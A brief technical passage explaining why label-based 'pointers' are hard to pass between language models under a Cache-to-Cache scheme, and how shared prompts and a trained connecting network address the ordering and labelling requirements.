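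Pointers are also difficult to transfer, because the receiving model can use a label such as "second pair" from the first model's cache only if it has the same pairs in the same order and a matching way of labelling them. Cache-to-Cache makes the first condition easy to meet by giving both models the same prompt, and training can teach the connecting network to translate the labels. If the receiving model had read the pairs in the opposite order, even a correctly translated label would lead it to the wrong attribute.
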